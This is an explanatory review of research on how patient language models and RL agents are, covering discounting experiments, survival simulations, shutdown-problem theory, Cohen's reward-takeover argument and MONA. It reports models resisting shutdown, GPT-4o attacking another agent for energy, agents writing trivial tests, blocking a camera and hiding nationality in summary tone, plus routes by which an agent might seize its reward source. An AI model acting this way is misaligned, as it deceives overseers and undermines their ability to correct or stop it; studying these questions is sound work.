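*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested how much a prompt can change a model's preference between sooner and later payments. The researchers gave 12 models lists of choices between small sums at different delays, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where each model would switch to the later payment. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Discount factors could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference between the two instructions was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o discounted more steeply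 when told to be future-oriented.

The two models that followed the instruction also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told they were living through a disaster. Their measured discount rates therefore depend largely on the prompt. Some of the other models may have had no preference to measure. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely.

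### Patient on a questionnaire

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire that psychologists often give to people. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a small sum today and a larger one after some days, and the answers give an estimate of k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. The human figures come from a 1999 study of heroin patients and people who did not use drugs.

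| Respondent | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-4B, answering as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 244 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of the people who did not use drugs. Even a model playing a heroin patient discounted the future much less than those people did.

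This patience disappeared when Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the method. For each question, they raised or lowered the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, slightly higher than the human figure, and an average of 0.076. When they asked it to reason first, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, and in the same series of choices it mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait.

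The models' written reasons were often a poor guide to their choices. Playing a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. Both times it wrote almost the same argument for taking the money immediately. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, and its stated reason was that waiting might help with impulse control. It seems to have drawn on what people write about recovering from addiction, whereas real heroin patients discount steeply.

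Earlier studies had found models less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that a GPT model discounted at about 170 to 220% a year, with higher rates when the prompt was in a language whose grammar marks the future strongly. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people over delays from one month to 50 years. Newer models may be more patient, but a change of method alone reversed the result for Qwen3-4B, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

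Some models' choices do not fit any sensible discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several Qwen, Llama and Olmo models a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, and worked out how much extra money each model needed to wait. The amount should rise with the delay. For Qwen3-4B it fell, as if someone wanted 30% more to wait a week but only 10% more to wait three months. Most of the other models did not show the normal rise either, though Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. Reasoning before answering made models more consistent in other kinds of choice, such as gambles, but did not reliably correct their choices about delay. A single estimate of k or γ is therefore a poor description of how such a model chooses.

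### Can a model avoid a payment that comes too late?

Patience is no use if the reward arrives after the agent needs it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models on an investment choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also stated a deadline by which the choice would be judged. If the deadline is one to five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so a model should choose it however patient it is. These are the shares of answers in which four of the models chose the ten-year payment:

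| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Only some frontier models (the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini) chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time when the deadline was between one and five years. Qwen3-4B was right only 24% of the time. It chose the late payment more often as the deadline moved from one year to five, as though a longer deadline were a hint to think long-term.

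Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same model, was right half the time, but its answers depended on the order of the two options. With a two-year deadline, it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order, mostly picking whichever option came first.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models passed by following a simple rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. But the only late payment in the test came at ten years, so a model that correctly checked which payment would arrive in time would make the same choices. Better evidence for a simple rule is that the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years. A test with late payments at three, six and eight years would distinguish the two explanations.

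The order of the options also mattered when the prompt gave no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Its average of 62% is therefore a poor measure of its patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment more than 90% of the time in either order. Even the smallest ten-year payment offered a return of about 18% a year, so its choices are consistent with a discount rate well below the 33% estimated for people.

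### Time preference inside one small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce these choices. The model passes text through 36 layers, each of which computes numbers called activations. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35.

One method was activation patching. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. The attention part of layer 24, which carries information between places in the text, had the largest effect. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term answers using only the activations, and it was right 99.2% of the time at layer 26.

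The model's activations represented lengths of time in order, from seconds to centuries. At the point where the user's message ends and the reply begins, the model turned this scale into a choice between the early and the late payment, so it had chosen before writing a word. This may explain how a model can represent a deadline in detail and still not use it when choosing.

The same layers also contained information about whether a chain of arithmetic had gone wrong, so they are not devoted solely to time. Copying the most influential attention layer restored around 90% of the original choice in the smallest Qwen models, but only 18 to 30% in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may be harder to study this way.

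The researchers used a technique called steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it runs, to change its time preference. At best, this made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one 3.4 times higher, which would shift a 50/50 choice to about 77/23. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, although time preference was easiest to read at layer 26.

Steering also changed the model's advice on open questions, such as how a team should handle a major challenge. When steered toward the long term, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose, and when steered toward the short term, it wrote about immediate communication and deadlines. Another language model scored the answers on a scale from −10 to 10, and steering moved the average score by up to 2.7 points toward the long term and 5.7 toward the short term. Even stronger steering made the output incoherent.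 The tests measured how long-term the answers were, not whether steering could teach the model to respect a deadline.

### Sharing a fishery

A language model may describe itself as patient and still exhaust a resource it depends on. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery for 12 months. In the fishing scenario, a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most of the models soon exhausted the resource, and none sustained it in more than 54% of runs. The 2025 reproduction described earlier had better results with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

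Steep discounting probably doesn't explain the collapses. Taking everything at once gives the group 100 tonnes, while taking half each month gives it a discounted total of 50/(1−γ) tonnes, where γ is the monthly discount factor. If the five agents decided together, they would hold back at any γ above 0.5. An agent may instead miscalculate how many fish will be left, or expect the others to take them first. Measuring a model's patience in this simulation would require giving one agent the whole lake.

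### Obeying an order to cross lethal ground

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether models would protect a simulated life without being told to. They placed agents on a grid where moving uses energy, food restores it and an agent with no energy dies. The prompt included these rules but no goal of staying alive.

In one experiment, researchers ordered an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and they warned it in the prompt that it would soon die if it stepped there.

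| Model | Obeyed when the path was safe | Obeyed when the path was lethal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Obedience fell from 100% to 33% in three of the eight models. The published percentages and standard deviations fit six runs per condition, which would mean that these models obeyed in all six runs on safe ground and in two of six on lethal ground. That difference could be chance in any one model, but chance is less likely to explain it in all three.

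An agent may have refused to cross because it expected the poison to kill it before it reached the treasure, rather than because it wanted to live. Crossing would then achieve nothing, and staying put would be a reasonable reading of the task. Agents that obeyed moved about 7 squares north in the dangerous version, compared with 13 or 14 in the safe one, so they may well have died on the way. In a better test, the agent would be assured that it would reach the treasure and die afterwards.

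In another experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of runs to take its energy, and the two Gemini models did so in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of runs. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

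GPT-4o attacked less when the scenario was presented as only a game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct, but a model playing a part could change just as much when given a different part. The original prompt mentioned death, killing and reproduction and asked the agent to describe its feelings, which strongly encourages a model to write a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that models picked up survival habits from human writing.

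When an agent in these simulations runs out of energy, the program removes a character from the grid, but the same model goes on answering other requests. The agents received no reward for surviving and learned nothing from dying, so we can't infer from their behaviour how a model would weigh its own shutdown against future reward.

### Giving up points to avoid pain

The test that comes closest to comparing pleasure maximisers with pain minimisers is a simple number game. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth its value in points. In one version, choosing 3 would also bring a brief pain. In the other, choosing 2 would bring a brief pleasure. The researchers rated the feeling's strength from 1 to 10 or used words such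 as "mild" and "intense", and ran each version 50 times. When neither pain nor pleasure was mentioned, every model chose 3 every time.

| Model | When 3 brought pain | When 2 brought pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switched to 2 when the pain was strong enough | Switched to 2 when the pleasure was strong enough |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched when the pain was strong enough | Almost always chose 3 |
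| GPT-4o | Switched, but clearly only on the number scale | Switched when the pleasure was strong enough |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at every level | Switched, but clearly only on the word scale |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoided pain at every level | Almost always chose 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Avoided pain at every level or refused to play | Often refused to play when the pleasure was intense |
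| Llama 3.1 405B | Responded somewhat on the number scale, ignored the word scale | Responded somewhat on the number scale, mostly ignored the word scale |

The ninth model, Llama 3.1 8B, often chose 1, which earned fewer points than 2 and had no other benefit. Seven of the nine models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure, and only Command R+ consistently did the opposite. Command R+ also went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", which suggests it did not rank that word as the most intense level of pain.

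Keeling and colleagues think safety training explains much of the difference in how models respond to pain and pleasure. A model trained to avoid harm may reject any option that mentions pain, however mild, and one trained to be helpful may ignore pleasure because the user asked for points. When Claude 3 Opus refused to play for intense pain, it said it would not encourage self-harm, and it connected intense pleasure with addiction. These explanations concern what a model has learned to say to users, so the results are weak evidence that any model is a pain minimiser in the sense used earlier. The pain and the points also come at the same time, so the game does not measure discounting.

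The pattern may also come from human writing. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which extends the experiment, warns that models may rely on the everyday meaning of "pain" and "pleasure" or simply compare levels of intensity. A model that has read many descriptions of pain can work out, without having any stake in the outcome, that a person would give up one point to avoid a pain of 9 but perhaps not a pain of 2.

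### Choices that follow a hidden state

In a later experiment, Berg and Kaiser (2026, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*) used steering to create positive or negative states directly, instead of describing them in words. They derived the steering pattern from the difference between a model's activations on passages about feelings such as contentment and its activations on passages about feelings such as dread. Without steering, a model first wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had it process the same text again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would choose.

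The visible text was identical in every condition, so only the model's stored calculations could affect the choice. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, negative steering made it favour the other, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The effect was almost absent in a model trained only to predict text. It appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, so copying human text does not fully explain it.

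Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to change its own steering without telling it what the steering did. The model often removed negative steering, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It removed random patterns less often. It did not tend to add positive steering, so in this one respect it behaved more like an agent avoiding pain than one seeking pleasure.

However, the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit to the zone. Steering also changed the model's predictions of what a person who had been to neither zone would choose. So the model seems to have learned that a zone was good or bad for anyone, not that it had enjoyed or disliked being there itself. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a related test, in which a model tries unlabelled buttons that raise, lower or leave unchanged its supposed pleasure. If these states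 motivate the model, it should be more likely to press a button again when the button has improved its state, much as an animal in severe pain is more motivated to seek a painkiller.

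## Is a longer horizon safer or more dangerous in an artificial agent?

An agent with a longer horizon has more reason to protect itself and whatever it depends on, but for the same reason it may gather power and resist correction. Which effect matters more depends on the agent's goals and abilities. Designers can shorten the horizon, but this reduces performance and may not prevent the agent from learning long-term goals.

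### Repairing itself and resisting its operators

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and will break down immediately unless it gives up 15 units of reward for a repair. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its future reward is worth 10, so it lets itself break down. With γ = 0.99, its future reward is worth 100, so it makes the repair. Now suppose the agent works perfectly, but its operators are about to switch it off and it could give up 15 units of reward to stop them. The numbers are the same, so only the agent with γ = 0.99 resists.

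Looking further ahead can make a machine safer in the everyday sense of avoiding accidents. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested agents with a safety shield, a backup system that takes over when an action could lead to danger. Agents that planned five steps ahead earned more reward and triggered the shield less often than agents that planned one step ahead. Planning nine steps ahead brought no lasting advantage over five. All the agents also estimated the long-term value beyond their last planned step, so even those that planned one step ahead took later rewards into account.

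*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes a longer horizon as neither good nor bad in itself. For example, a recommendation system that plans further ahead can account for whether content creators, as well as users, will stay on the platform. This may benefit creators, but it also gives the system an incentive to influence more people.

### Taking over the source of reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent may seize control of whatever delivers its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer gives the agent that number as its reward. The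 designers hope the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

The argument has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Two of them fit all its experience equally well, since its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
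3. The agent has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers prefer.
4. Testing is cheap. The agent could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it would find that its reward follows the paper.
5. An agent with enough ways to act could probably gain lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest for control, if winning is possible.

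If all six hold, the agent does best by securing the camera, and improving the world no longer matters to it. It also has to stop people from ever removing the paper or switching the agent off. Cohen thinks it would keep using resources to make its reward slightly more secure, for example by cutting the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. People would then have to compete with it for the energy they need to grow food. The rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation also pursued a reward that no longer served its purpose, but they couldn't stop people from taking the lever away.

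Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent's surroundings. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than "reward comes from a computer on Earth that records wins", so the program may never consider the second hypothesis. An agent that works with cameras and computers already needs a detailed model of them, so the second kind of hypothesis adds little complexity.

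The horizon matters most to the fourth premise. Suppose a test costs 2 and has an even chance of revealing a way to raise the agent's reward from 0.8 to 1 at every later step. The expected gain is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, so the agent runs the test only at the higher γ. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent would not behave as the argument predicts.

Some researchers object that reward shapes an agent during training without becoming what the agent wants. Cohen replies that an agent that has to work out new goals as it goes, such as one that keeps facing unfamiliar video games, must treat some observation as evidence of success. It can then tamper with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. This reply is good for agents that keep learning from reward while they work, but weaker for a model that receives no reward after training.

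### A proposed ban

Cohen does not expect less capable agents to attempt a takeover, because people would notice and switch them off. If he is right, an agent could pass every safety test until it became capable enough to succeed. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extend the concern from agents trained on reward to long-term planning agents in general. They propose prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable ones and strictly controlling the resources needed to do so.

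*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains why an agent with a long horizon is hard to test. Testers may have to give the agent a chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. A simulated chance is safer, but an agent that recognises the simulation has a reason to behave well until it leaves.

### Patience and the off switch

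The philosopher Elliott Thornley used decision theory to study the same problem in a 2024 paper, *The shutdown problem*. Thornley considers an agent that can affect the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. The agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will try to stop anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it will try to get the button pressed.

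Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more reward to influence whether they are shut down. Suppose an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step faces a 50% chance of immediate shutdown and can reduce it to 10%. It would give up as much as 4 units of reward to do so at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and as much as 40 at γ = 0.99.

A 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár also depends on how patient the agent is. They assume that training leaves an agent equally likely to have learned any reward function that gives the right behaviour in training. Suppose one of these functions gives 1 per step for being shut down and 0 for staying in some other state, and reaching that state gives a reward of −5. An equally likely function swaps these two per-step rewards. Under that function, avoiding shutdown is worth −1 at γ = 0.8 and 4 at γ = 0.9, so only the more patient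 agent avoids it. If there are many such states, most possible reward functions make a patient agent avoid shutdown.

### Which assumptions are missing?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these results are too weak to support arguments about existential risk, which depend on it being hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

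One familiar argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent continues to exist. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them. So the argument also needs assumptions about all of the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out the information in a shutdown request. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it has reason to believe something is about to go badly wrong. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. To predict that agents will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, we would have to assume that they will badly misunderstand human preferences, or be largely indifferent to them, even after an emphatic warning.

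Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it never saw one in training. It may likewise apply what it has learned about shutdown requests to new situations.

Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance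 in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance, and points out that nobody in the experiment was at risk of serious harm. The models also had an unfinished task, so the results are weak evidence about whether they value their own future.

If an agent cares about the harm it might cause, patience can make it easier to shut down. Suppose an agent concludes from a shutdown request that carrying on will bring 1 per step for ten steps and −5 per step after that, while shutdown is worth zero. Carrying on is worth 1.8 at γ = 0.8, so the agent resists, but −10.9 at γ = 0.9, so it accepts shutdown. Thornley's result still holds, because the patient agent would give up more to influence whether it is shut down, but here it would do so to bring the shutdown about.

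Thorstad does not discuss the argument about taking over reward, and the reply to Thornley does not work against it. An agent that only wants the camera to see a high number learns from a shutdown request that people are about to cut off its reward. Such an agent is indifferent to human preferences, which Thorstad says the other arguments merely assume. The disagreement is therefore largely about what advanced agents will learn to want, and Cohen's third premise needs more evidence than the magic box example can provide.

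### The cost of not caring how long a run lasts

Negative rewards can make an agent indifferent to survival or eager to die. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In a simple grid, the agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. The training rewards it for collecting as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, and for ending up with short and long runs equally often. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

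Thorstad objects that a neutral agent ignores a good reason to prefer a longer run. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent makes the run longer and gets 100, while the neutral agent does so only half the time and averages 50.5. If there were ten possible lengths and only the longest offered the 100 coins, the neutral agent would get them in a tenth of its runs. Yet it would get a perfect score on the study's measure of usefulness, which compares it only with other agents whose runs last equally long.

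Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting without better evidence that agents will resist shutdown when it matters. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning. The loss also arises only when the agent can extend its own run, which may be the power designers least want it to use.

### Planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead

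A designer can also shorten the horizon directly. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans as though the world will end in N steps. At each step it works out the best plan for the next N steps, takes the first action and starts again. Holtman gives three safety benefits:

- The agent never starts a project that pays off only after N steps, so overseers have fewer possible plans to worry about.
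- Mistakes in how its reward function values the distant future have no immediate effect.
- If people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to look ahead.

An agent that looks ten steps ahead won't spend ten steps building a tool that becomes useful on the eleventh. But it can make a series of smaller investments that each pay off within ten steps, and these may eventually make it powerful. A short horizon is therefore a less reliable limit on the agent's eventual power than on its plans.

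The agent can also still destroy itself. Suppose it earns 1 per step and looks ten steps ahead. If it is offered a fatal prize of 20 only once, it will accept, because 20 is more than the 10 it would earn by surviving. If the offer stays open, it survives because at every step it plans to take the prize on the tenth step of its new plan, and so never takes it, like the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example.

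A time limit in the real world is harder to enforce. Cohen thinks an agent that cares only about the next hour of reward would probably be safe, because an hour is too short to take over the world. But if a clock signals the end of the hour, the agent may be able to gain more reward by disabling the clock. The designer then has to consider how long disabling it would take.

Cohen's design puts the agent and a human operator in a sealed room. The agent answers questions on a screen, the operator rewards it, and the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might flatter or deceive the operator, but it would gain no reward from influencing events after the operator leaves. It could still learn from earlier episodes, because how much experience an agent learns from is separate from how far into the future it seeks reward. The main drawback is that the agent can help the outside world only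 through what the operator understands and takes away.

### Optimising one step with a far-sighted overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to train an agent for long tasks without rewarding it for long-term plans of its own. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action prepares for a later one and neither is enough alone.

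Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of present and later rewards. MONA instead chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a score for how much the action seems to improve the agent's future prospects. The agent's discount factor is effectively zero, and any reward for foresight comes from the overseer. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward but lets the agent cheat for a reward of 10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, ordinary training credits that action with 9. MONA credits it with nothing unless the overseer thinks it is useful.

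Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its present action, for example by making a bad action look good.

### Writing easy tests and blocking the camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its code could then pass them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had not seen.

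With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on the unseen tests. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training, and ran each ten times, but only ordinary training gave the test-writing step credit for the code's later success. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which may have affected what it learned.

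The other experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The episode was supposed to end after one box, when the camera detected it falling in. But the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in. If pushing in one box as intended took 10 steps, the agent would earn 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 30 steps would earn it 1.7.

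An agent that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval scores, pushed in one box and stopped. Agents with longer horizons learned to cheat by blocking the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, the agent did well without cheating at some intermediate horizon, but a designer would have to find that horizon and might not always recognise cheating.

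A third experiment showed why approval should not depend on what happens later. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. MONA prevented this when another model scored the summary itself, but the hidden signals returned when the score came from having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision.

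### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA does not stop cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think such cheating is often easier to detect if the steps are small enough for the overseer to judge.

MONA may also reduce performance, because the agent doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. In 2025 they recommended monitoring and correcting existing systems, and saving MONA for much more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

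### Does short-horizon training produce short-horizon goals?

In Holtman's design, the horizon is part of the calculation that chooses each action, so the designer knows its length. MONA shortens the horizon of the training process, but the trained model may still plan further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict only the next word can write coherent paragraphs. They add that a model may have acquired a "character" that pursues reward hacks even though MONA training does not encourage them.

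*Open Problems with Myopia* considers a model that deceives its trainers. A short horizon should discourage deception that gives up reward now for more later, but a model with long-term goals may be able to deceive without giving up any reward. Like the model that comes to want gold coins over all time, it may earn full reward in training, in this case by behaving well so that people will deploy it.

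The experiments do not settle this, because they measured cheating on the tasks the models trained on. A stronger test would be to give a model trained with MONA a new task where it could gain an obvious long-term advantage by giving up immediate reward, and check whether it does.

### Longer tasks in 2026

The choice of horizon matters more as agents take on longer work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, reports that the length of task these agents can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, has grown roughly exponentially. It cautions that it is unclear how well this measure compares different generations of models or predicts performance in real workplaces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that real tasks can require an agent to use software tools dozens of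 times, and describes training agents for such tasks with reinforcement learning.

An agent can complete a long task without caring about the distant future. With MONA, an agent could work through a thousand steps while each step earned credit only for its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. But developers have a commercial reason to reward the finished result. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which proposes a way to improve agents' long-term planning, warns that better planning could also help them exploit flaws in their reward or pursue harmful long-term objectives.

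Developers are already moving some of the reward from results to individual steps, for practical reasons. Chen and colleagues found that a single score at the end of a task becomes less informative as the task gets longer, because it doesn't show which steps helped. Rewarding individual steps resembles MONA, but if developers calculate a step's score from how the task later turned out, as some methods do, the agent again has a reason to prepare hacks in advance.

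Step-by-step rewards can also encourage cheating within a step. When Liang and colleagues removed a penalty for repetition from their training method, the agent repeatedly clicked the same button or called the same tool to collect short-term reward without making progress. The penalty fixed that problem, which was easy to see, but an overseer of a thousand-step task would have to judge a thousand actions well enough to catch less obvious tricks. Grouping the actions into larger steps would require fewer judgments but leave more room for cheating within each step.
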